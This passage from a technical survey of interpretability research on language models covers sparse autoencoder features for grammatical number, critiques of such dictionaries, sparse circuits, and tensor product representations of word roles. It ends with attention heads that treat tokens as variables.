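Here x is the feature's activation in a random singular sentence, and y is its activation in a random plural sentence. A δ of 1 or −1 means the singular and plural activations do not overlap, and the cut-off was ±0.7.

To measure effects on behaviour, they compared the probabilities of singular and plural forms for 367 verbs, giving less weight to verbs the model was unlikely to use. A single pair such as "is" and "are" would have been misleading, because a feature for the progressive ("is running") also affects it. They then gave a feature the value it had in the partner sentence and calculated

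strength = (score after the swap − original score) / (partner's score − original score)

If the preference for singular verbs is −1 after "The men in the park" and 2 after "The man in the park", the difference is 3. A swap that raises the plural sentence's preference to 0.8 covers 1.8 of that difference, so the strength is 1.8 / 3, or 0.6. The table gives the results for the main number feature in each model's token embeddings. In each cell, the first figure is for removing the plural value and the second is for adding it to a singular sentence.

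| Model | Relative clause | Phrase | Nearer noun as subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

Nearly all the number features in the embeddings were active for plural nouns and low for singular ones. Only one, in Llama, was active for singular nouns instead. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, which linguists call a privative system. They think this reflects the training text. The autoencoder may also contribute, because its bias b_d can absorb whatever most nouns have in common, possibly including being singular. Removing the plural mark had more effect than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but Llama's main feature showed the opposite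 pattern, so this difference isn't general.

The "plural" features were also only partly abstract. Pythia had several, each for a different range of meanings. One responded most strongly to nouns for people, such as "teachers" and "voters", another to nouns for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third to nouns related to art, learning and religion, such as "poems" and "churches". The larger models had fewer features for grammatical number, and one was clearly dominant in each model.

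In Pythia, a feature at the output favours singular verbs by default, and a plural subject affects the verb mainly by suppressing that feature. Information about whether the subject is singular or plural reaches the last word of the sentence by two routes. One runs directly from the subject. The other passes through the word after the subject, such as "that", where a singular feature suppresses a later feature for plural verbs. A plural noun suppresses the singular feature, which lets the plural-verb feature activate.

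This indirect route seems to cause a familiar kind of agreement error. The verb after "The lawyers that the minister" should be singular. But when the outer subject is plural, the model copies the plural-verb feature onto every word of the relative clause, where it interferes with the correct singular agreement. Removing the feature from the clause's last word strengthened the model's preference for a singular verb. Another plural-verb feature, at the output, also promoted Portuguese *são*, French *sont* and Italian *hanno*, which fits the finding that number directions transfer between languages.

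When Solinsky and Pakhomov raised one feature's value at the end of a sentence with a relative clause, it strongly promoted plural verbs. In normal use, however, its value there depended on whether the noun inside the clause was singular or plural, so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with the main subject.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also studied how attention heads find the subject. They trained autoencoders on the heads' queries and keys, and tested one head that carried 56 per cent of the effect of a plural-noun feature on a plural-verb feature. For 11.04 per cent of the features in the dictionary, removing the feature from the query weakened this link by more than half, compared with 11.62 per cent for random vectors. The dictionary was thus no better than random vectors at explaining where the head attends. The study explains what information reaches the verb much better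 than how the head selects the noun it comes from.

### Objections to the dictionaries

Training the same autoencoder twice does not give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared. TopK autoencoders were less stable across runs than those with a penalty on total activation. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

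Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms and had little effect individually. Groups of unstable features also covered the same few dimensions from run to run, even though the individual features differed. Instability therefore weakens claims about an exact inventory of features more than claims about a feature with large effects. Even so, counts of features remain doubtful, because Solinsky and Pakhomov found pairs of plural features that behaved almost identically and suspect that their autoencoders had split single features in two.

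Autoencoders also produce features with plausible labels from networks that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Similarly, Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variance in nearly all parts of the trained Pythia model, and about the same share in the untrained version.

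This is probably because a network with random weights still preserves patterns in the text. The word "dogs" starts from the same random embedding every time, so its later vectors resemble one another, and a feature for "dogs" is easy to find and label. A good label or an accurate reconstruction of the vectors is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned anything. Changing a feature and measuring the effect on the output is a better test, because an untrained network has no systematic preference for grammatical verbs that changing a plural feature could reverse.

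Simpler methods do better than autoencoders for several practical purposes. Feldhus and Kopf cite results by Smith and colleagues (2025) in which autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that even simple baselines steered a model's output better than autoencoders did. These results weaken the case for using autoencoders to detect or control a known concept. They matter less for discovering concepts, since a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already chosen.

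A feature may also be unnecessary to the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined features that respond to one word and its variants, so their correct labels are hardly in doubt. They subtracted each feature from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of 208 layers across five models, the drop was significantly larger than for comparable features of other kinds, but the average effects were often small.

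| Kind of word | Mean change in score | Features with a change above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.52 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.22 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.07 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.06 | 13% |

A change of −0.06 lowers a word's odds by about 6 per cent if the other scores stay the same. Function words such as "the" and "of", which mark much of the grammatical structure in English, depended more on their features than ordinary nouns did.

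How much a feature mattered also varied with the dictionary. Cho and colleagues deleted a word's feature and checked whether the word stayed close to its original rank in a reading of the same layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did for 98 per cent of features, so other features could evidently make up for the missing one. In Gemma 3 1B, it did for 91 per cent with one set of autoencoders and 68 per cent with another, so a claim that the model needs a feature holds only relative to a particular dictionary.

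### What the weights say about a feature

Liu and Deng argue that labels taken from texts describe when a feature is active but not what it does. They instead work out its function from the weights, without needing any text or a second language model. The dot product of a feature's direction with the vector the model uses to score a token shows whether the feature promotes that token. Comparing the encoder's weights for the feature with the token embeddings shows which tokens activate it.

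Liu and Deng called a feature semantic if the ten tokens it promoted most were similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified. This share depends on thresholds that they set partly by inspection, but the result suggests that many features cannot be labelled simply by the words they promote. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly detected input tokens and features in late layers mostly predicted output tokens.

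Other features direct attention. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads, which shows how the feature would change what a token attends to and how much attention it attracts. This method avoids the separate dictionary for queries and keys that failed for Solinsky and Pakhomov. Deleting the features that stood out for queries or keys changed the predicted attention pattern more than deleting comparable features did. The median ratio was 43 to 2,161 for queries and 9 to 37 for keys, depending on the layer and model.

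Deleting semantic features also had clear effects, changing the score of the predicted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, far above the averages that Cho and colleagues found. Part of the difference arises because Liu and Deng tested each feature on the passage that activated it most, so their results show what a feature can do at its strongest. Those passages may be unrepresentative, a risk that also affects feature labels. Liu and Deng also did not test whether the attention features follow grammatical relations.

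### Circuits made of neurons

Much of the case for autoencoders rests on the belief that neurons are too tangled to explain a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute this with an experiment on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of components that can do a task without the rest. To test a circuit C, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and calculated

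faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed. If the gap is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every neuron fixed and 3.8 for the circuit, its faithfulness is 0.95. They also fixed only the neurons in the circuit, which should destroy the model's preference if the circuit is complete.

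A circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each word, was nearly perfect on both tests. Circuits built from autoencoder features had to be about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because the comparisons used the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The activations have natural axes because the MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, but no comparable operation singles out the axes of the output.

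The neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily have clear meanings. The same 200 neurons could respond to unrelated things in other texts, so the result doesn't refute superposition. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that their fuller circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their neuron labels had mixed success in a second task, with questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Changing one neuron with a label about state capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. But in the Dallas example, changing a group of neurons labelled as representing states in general didn't change the top answer.

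### Training a network to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent neurons from mixing several concepts, instead of separating the concepts after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small GPT-style models on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't easily mix several concepts. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

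The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, which is small enough to describe completely. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

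Sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the strongest models. Only some nodes in the circuits kept a single meaning across all the training text, and in harder tasks concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

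There is some evidence that ordinary models contain similar circuits, though this is less certain. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation type in the sparse model and used the maps to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

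The sparse model's circuit for closing nested lists estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

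## Vectors that bind words to grammatical and logical roles

Language models respond differently to "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs", so their vectors must record which word fills which role, even if a list of active features omits this information. A formula from cognitive science, 30 years older than the transformer, describes one way to store it. In several experiments, replacing a network's own vectors with vectors built from this formula had little effect on its answers.

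### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, with cats = (2, 1) and dogs = (1, 3). The nouns add up to (3, 4) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and adding a vector for "chase" changes both sums by the same amount, so the two sentences get the same vector. A network that combines several pieces of information needs some way to mark which goes with which. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and it arises wherever arrangement matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

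One solution is to give every combination of word and role its own vector, so that "cats as subject" and "cats as object" have unrelated vectors. This separates the two sentences, but it requires very many vectors, and nothing learned about "cats" as a subject would carry over to "cats" as an object.

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation instead. Each filler (here, a word) has a vector f, and each role has a vector r. The code for a filler in a role is the tensor product f ⊗ r, a matrix that contains every product of a number in f with a number in r. The code for the whole sentence is the sum of these matrices. With subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and leaving out the verb, the two sentences have different codes. (A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.)

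| Sentence | Subject | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | [2 0; 1 0] | [0 1; 0 3] | [2 1; 1 3] |
| dogs chase cats | [1 0; 3 0] | [0 2; 0 1] | [1 2; 3 1] |

A multiplication called unbinding recovers the filler. Multiplying the first sum by the subject vector (1, 0) gives (2 × 1 + 1 × 0, 1 × 1 + 3 × 0) = (2, 1), which is "cats". The same multiplication on the second sum gives (1, 3), which is "dogs". The same vector represents "cats" in either role, so the code has reusable parts, as a symbol system does.

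The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If the object vector were (1, 1), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would be [3 1; 4 3], and multiplying it by (1, 0) would give (3, 4), the sum of the two noun vectors. Multiplying it by (1, −1) instead would give (2, 1) again, because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Such a multiplier exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise unbinding is approximate, though it can still be accurate.

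### Fitting the formula to a network

A trained network stores vectors rather than matrices, and is unlikely to use such tidy coordinates. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore add a linear transformation:

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

W turns the matrix into a vector of the right length and can stretch or rotate it. The bias b accounts for what all the inputs have in common.

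In their method, DISCOVER, the analyst first lists the fillers and roles in each input. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the mean squared error between E and the network's own vector. The analyst then replaces the network's vector with E and runs the rest of the network to produce an answer. The approximation accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the whole answer is correct. The fitting doesn't use the network's answers, so the method avoids the main weakness of alignment search, which is that it trains a direction to produce the desired output.

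Nothing guarantees a good fit, because the formula imposes strict rules. If the roles are first, second and third place, for example, the codes for lists of letters must satisfy

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

Most ways of turning lists into vectors would break this rule.

McCoy and colleagues first tested small networks that copied lists of up to six letters, reversed them, or interleaved letters from the two ends. They trained a feed-forward network, a recurrent network and two kinds of transformer ten times on each task. The first kind was an ordinary transformer, which has a vector for every letter, so no single vector needs to hold much. In the second kind, the half of the network that wrote the output could read only the first vector, which therefore had to encode the whole list.

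The best roles gave each letter's position counted from both ends. With these roles, average accuracy was above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 0.973 in the other. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to adding up the letter vectors, fitted poorly on three tasks and fairly well only for networks that sorted lists alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

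The number of roles does not explain these results. A scheme that defined a letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles, but it always did worse than two-ended positions, which had 21. However, a scheme can also succeed when it includes more information than the network's own code. Two-ended positions would fit a network that only counted from the left, since they include that count. A good fit therefore shows that some tensor product code can replace the network's vectors, but not exactly which roles the network uses.

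The analyst also has to propose the roles. An earlier version of the method, from 2020, learned its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues chose tasks whose structure they already understood so they could study how networks encode structure without also having to discover what the structure was.

### The full stop at the end of a sentence

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose which ones to approximate. They began with the full stop, which in a GPT-style model is the first token whose vector can draw on the whole sentence. They studied five layers in each of seven models, from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

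To check that this vector holds the sentence, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from it. The decoder was always right on sentences like "The spy helped the poet". Counting only word-for-word reconstructions, it was typically right more than 85 per cent of the time on lists of three to five nouns, and more than 50 per cent on sentences with more complex structures.

They then gave the decoder vectors from the fitted formula. On the lists, vectors based on two-ended positions did about as well as the real vectors. On the short sentences, vectors based on subject, verb and object roles gave perfect accuracy. But the subject of these sentences is always the second word and the object always the fifth, so this result can't show whether the real vectors encode grammatical roles or just positions.

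McCoy and colleagues defined a word's syntactic role as the chain of dependency labels between the word and the root of the parse. On the complex sentences, where these roles can be distinguished from two-ended positions, the positions consistently fitted better, even when the decoder's task was to write out a parse of the sentence. The vector at the full stop seems to record mainly the order of the words.

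These models may still represent grammatical roles in another form. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether linear probes could tell from the residual stream if a noun was the doer or the receiver of an action. The test sentences included active, passive and several other constructions, balanced so that position alone could not reveal the role. The probes recovered the role almost perfectly in Qwen3.6 27B and two Gemma 3 models.

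The same probes performed close to chance on a small part of the residual stream whose directions correspond to words in the vocabulary. They did better on a random part of the same size. Removing the active word directions impaired the handling of roles more than it impaired a comparison task in only one of the three models. A tool that translates a vector into a list of words can therefore miss a role that the model represents.

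McCoy and colleagues also found that, for the complex sentences, the decoder did better with the formula's vectors than with the model's real vectors, even though it had trained on the real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96 per cent of the sentences from the formula's vectors and 71 per cent from the model's own. They conclude that the real vectors follow the tensor product structure imperfectly and that the formula gives a cleaner version of it. This fits their view that networks implement symbol systems only approximately.

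However, the comparison is uneven because the formula starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore details that the real vector has lost. The result is good evidence about the code the decoder learned to read, but it doesn't show that the language model keeps that much information at the full stop.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

A separate decoder may also use information that the language model ignores. McCoy and colleagues therefore put the formula's vectors back into GPT-OSS while it performed six tasks. Three were to solve problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, choose the conclusion that follows from two premises, and work out what a short Python program returns. The other three were to turn an English sentence into the passive, the present tense or a yes/no question.

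They replaced the vectors of all input tokens that could differ between examples, at all 25 layers (counting the embeddings), and then let the model write its answer. In the most successful version of the formula, each token's vector contains the token itself and every earlier one. An earlier token's role pairs its position with the current token's position. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the role of "spy" at "poet" combines "subject noun" with "object noun", so "spy" can contribute differently to the vector at "poet" than to the vector at "helped".

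With these roles, GPT-OSS came within 2.36 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76 per cent on the logic problems, 94 per cent on passives and above 96 per cent on the rest. Versions that put only the current token into each vector did worse, which suggests that the model's vectors combine several role-filler pairs.

The analysts supplied much of the structure in this formula. They wrote a parsing procedure for each task, and in arithmetic a digit's role specified which operators had come before it and whether it was negative. The inputs also followed templates. Each arithmetic problem had three numbers between −9 and 9, and a small grammar generated the sentences. McCoy and colleagues expect that extending the method to a wider range of text will require a way to discover the roles automatically.

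On the three grammatical tasks, roles based only on word order did nearly as well as the task-specific ones. The task-specific scheme had more roles in five of the six tasks (for example, 1,130 versus 993 for passives), which might explain a small advantage. On the logic problems, it had fewer roles and still did better. Overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes sentences by grammar rather than word order.

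### Editing one role or filler

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, changing one pair should change the model's answer to match. In the matrix for "cats chase dogs", subtracting "cats as subject" and adding "dogs as subject" gives [1 1; 3 3], the code for "dogs chase dogs". McCoy and colleagues made the same kind of edit to the networks' real vectors:

h_new = h − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r)

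They could also keep the filler and change the role, for example by moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. The replacement activation comes from the fitted formula, whereas activation patching copies it from a run on another sentence.

These edits almost always worked in the small networks, and at the full stops they worked nearly as often as the decoder succeeded on unedited vectors. GPT-OSS required more changes because the formula puts a trace of each word into all later vectors, so turning "spy" into "astronaut" means editing every vector from "spy" onwards. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, the model gave the answer that fitted the edited input 90.3 per cent of the time on average. The table gives some examples.

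| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number, as from −2 + 3 × −4 to −2 + 8 × −4 | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

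Most of these are above the average, so some of the other types must have failed more often. The last three come from the task of putting sentences into the present tense. Moving the relative clause required a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural, so the edit affected agreement as well as word order.

Editing only the vector at the changed word usually worked almost as well when the edit replaced a filler, but accuracy fell substantially when it changed a role. GPT-OSS thus seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over many tokens. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys rather than by adding position vectors to the residual stream, so these edits can't work simply by adjusting a built-in position code.

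A further test checked whether the edits change grammatical structure or only word order. One edit moves "popular" to "librarian" in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian". Another does the same in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Both move the adjective from the fifth word to the eighth, but only the first makes it describe the object of the main verb. If the edits only affected position, each should also work on the other sentence.

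With prepositional phrases, as in this example, the edits worked 94 to 100 per cent of the time on the right sentence and at most 7 per cent of the time on the wrong one. This is much better evidence of grammatical roles than the overall fit. With relative clauses, the edits worked at least 98 per cent of the time on the right sentence, but in some conditions they also worked fairly often on the wrong one, up to 61 per cent of the time. Position, or something else the two edits share, evidently still matters there.

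### Leaving out pairs

Even a formula that fits well and supports accurate edits might not bind fillers to roles systematically. If its filler and role vectors are long enough, it can store an unrelated code for every pair. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula again without certain pairs. In the letter tasks, for example, the fitting data included C but never in third place, where it appeared in the test lists. The networks' own training data did include such pairs, so the test examines how the networks encode the pairs, not whether they can generalise to new ones.

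If each pair had an unrelated code, the best strategy would be to place the familiar letters and guess the order of the rest. With n missing pairs, a guess is right one time in n!, or half the time for two pairs and a sixth for three. McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning on two networks whose codes they had built. The formula fitted both networks when no pairs were missing. When pairs were missing, it still fitted the network with a tensor product code but failed completely for the one with a random vector for each pair.

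The formula clearly beat the guessing strategy for all the small networks except the ordinary transformer that interleaved letters. It also did so for the full stops in all seven language models, though not always in the first layer, and for all six tasks in GPT-OSS except arithmetic.

McCoy and colleagues got these results by adding a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. The table shows the accuracy in GPT-OSS with two missing pairs, where guessing would give 0.50. The figures are for the same examples they used to tune the penalty.

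| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Logic problems | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Python programs | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Passives | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Present tense | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the full stops, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90 in the three models used to tune it. Without the penalty, the formula had probably stored each pair separately, since the same language models gave good results once the penalty discouraged this.

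The failure in arithmetic is harder to interpret. With only ten digits and three places, GPT-OSS could easily have learned a separate code for each pairing of digit and place. But having so few digits also leaves less data for fitting the formula, so the failure could instead reflect a poor fit. Success on the other tasks does not imply that the networks would handle new combinations correctly. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic codes only for combinations that appeared in training.

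### Other methods derived from the same formula

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that the formula can also account for several methods that researchers developed separately. They fitted it to sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They used three language models and three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector.

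A linear probe follows from unbinding. To find the word in a given role, one can multiply the network's vector, after subtracting b, by

W_probe = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

W⁺ approximately reverses W, recovering the matrix of role-filler pairs. The multiplier u unbinds the role, I is the identity matrix, and F compares the result with every known filler. These steps are all linear, so they form a linear probe that needs no training of its own. This probe identified the subject of a sentence correctly 100 per cent of the time in the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, compared with 99.8 per cent for a trained probe. In ModernBERT, another embedding model, it was right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent for a trained probe.

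The constructed probes also tended to fail where trained ones did. In one recurrent network that reversed lists, a trained probe identified the first item only 58.7 per cent of the time and a constructed probe 57.3 per cent, while both always identified the last item correctly.

The formula also predicts that vectors support analogies, because shared pairs cancel. For example, the vector for "the doctor will see the patient", minus the one for "the doctor will help the student", plus the one for "the lawyer will help the student", should give the vector for "the lawyer will see the patient". Analogies that used the formula's prediction for the change from doctor to lawyer were at least as accurate as those that used only real vectors.

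Activation patching depends on the same kind of difference. If two sentences differ only in whether the subject is "linguist" or "actor", their vectors should differ by

W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

Zhang and McCoy built patches from this difference and compared them with ordinary patches at every layer and token position. The effects of the two kinds of patch correlated at above 0.999 in all three language models.

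One sparse autoencoder feature was constructed for each pair of a word (the filler) and a role, such as "actor as subject". In ModernBERT, these features were more active on a sentence that contained their pair than on one that didn't 99.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for an ordinary TopK autoencoder, which has to find its features without labels. A dictionary of such features records who did what to whom, but as a flat list it would not show that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a filler.

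Most of these derivations would also work without systematic binding. Shared pairs would cancel in an analogy even if "doctor as subject" had its own unrelated vector, and patching and autoencoder features would also work in that case. The stronger evidence again comes from testing on pairs left out of the fitting. When Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to the embedding models, they excluded seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The formula then explained 95 per cent of the variance on sentences with the excluded pairs, compared with 97 per cent on other test sentences.

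The formula explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in the embedding models, but only 64 to 74 per cent at the full stops in the language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because language models are not trained to represent a sentence in the vector at its full stop. The sentences differed only in subject, verb and object, and the formula adds a separate contribution from each. The remaining variance must therefore come either from imperfect fitting or from particular combinations of words, which such a sum cannot capture.

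Related evidence comes from a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier researchers could read the board from its activations with 192 directions, one for each of three states (empty, current player's piece or opponent's piece) on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with one vector for each square, as a role, and one for each state, as a filler. A learned linear map turns the activations into a matrix B, and the score for state c on square s is

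score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe matched the 99 per cent accuracy of the earlier ones with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Two directions per square are enough to distinguish three states and would already reduce the total to 65,536, so most of the reduction has little to do with shared structure. When Lee and colleagues used the probe to change the state of a square in the model's activations, the model's next moves fitted the altered board with almost no errors. But ordinary probe directions did this too, so this result is weaker evidence for separate codes for squares and states than the tests with missing pairs.

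### How a transformer could compute such a code

A fitted formula describes a network's vectors but not the computation that produces them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks actually multiply filler vectors by role vectors. Several other proposed binding schemes are special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't show which scheme a network uses.

Smolensky et al. (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, designed a language for symbolic programs and compiled the programs into a new type of transformer. The language can express any computation, so a network of this type can in principle carry out any symbolic procedure. But this does not show whether a transformer would learn such mechanisms from text.

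## Attention mechanisms that treat tokens as variables

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues hand-built a transformer that infers hidden syntactic structure from examples in its prompt and then reasons over that structure. It does so perfectly, and every step can be explained because they designed it. In a trained model, researchers have to find the mechanism, and they have mostly looked among the attention heads, which carry information from one token to another.

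### Induction heads

The simplest relevant mechanism is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. It continues a sequence that has started to repeat. If a text contains "yi ptest" and later "yi" again, the head predicts "ptest". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies each token's identity into the residual stream of the next token. The vector at "ptest" therefore records that the previous token was "yi". At the second "yi", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "ptest" and copies it into the prediction.

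This works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training, so an induction head already has some of the generality of a rule. But it can only continue a literal repetition. Consider these three lines, the last of which is incomplete:

iac ilege iac
ptest yi ptest
ks ixe

A person would continue with "ks", because the third item in each line repeats the first. "Ixe" has not occurred before, so an induction head has nothing to copy. (In the actual prompts a separator stands between the items, but different tokens come after it each time, so matching the separator doesn't help either.)

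### A rule over arbitrary tokens

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave language models problems that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. The tokens came at random from the model's vocabulary, so familiar associations between words could not help. After two examples, Llama 3.1 70B completed the third line correctly 95 per cent of the time. Psychologists had used similar patterns with seven-month-old infants in 1999 to argue that human cognition includes symbol processing.

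Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do this in sequence. The table follows the ABA problem above.

| Kind of head | Layers | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Third token of each example | The identical first token | "First place" |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | End of the prompt | Third tokens of the examples | "First place" |
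| Retrieval | Late | End of the prompt | First token of the last line | "ks" |

A symbol abstraction head compares tokens through its queries and keys, but its value vectors carry a token's place within the example instead of its identity. In an ABA pattern, the head at the second "iac" attends to the first "iac" and copies "first place". It copies the same thing at the second "ptest", an unrelated token, so "first place" functions as the variable A. In an ABB pattern, the head would attend to the second token and copy "second place", or B. The retrieval head then does the reverse, using the variable to look up a token.

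To test this, Yang and colleagues paired the ABA prompt with an ABB prompt made from the same tokens: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". The examples end in "iac" and "ptest" in both prompts, and the correct answer is "ks" in both. If an activation held only the identity of a token, copying it from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it held the variable, the answer should move from "ks" to "ixe". They measured

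s = [z(ixe) − z(ks)] after patching − [z(ixe) − z(ks)] before patching

where z is the model's score for a token before the softmax. Patching the third tokens of the examples had an effect in early layers, and patching the end of the prompt had an effect in the middle layers. To find retrieval heads, they instead kept the rule the same and swapped the last two tokens of the prompt. That patch took effect in later layers. A positive s shows a shift towards the predicted answer but doesn't require the model to switch to it.

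Removing the heads gave stronger evidence. When Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, one after another, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads from the same layers lowered it as far only when almost none of the model's 5,120 heads remained. The attention patterns also matched the predictions and were sharper in the second example than in the first.

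### How abstract the variables are

If an attention head's output represents a variable, it should be similar for "iac" and "ptest" when both stand for the variable A, and different for "iac" when it stands for A than when it stands for B. Yang and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were across many prompts, then correlated those similarities with the pattern expected if the head represents variables and the pattern expected if it represents tokens.

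| Heads | Correlation with variables | Correlation with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The order is right, but the output of the abstraction heads still contains some information about token identity. Their keys fit the account less well. They should hold the tokens that the head compares, but they matched the variables (0.62) better than the tokens (0.22). Part of the output seems to be independent of the tokens. For both abstraction and symbolic induction heads, a linear probe trained to tell A from B on one set of tokens was more than 98 per cent accurate on a completely different set. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model implements a symbolic process or approximates one.

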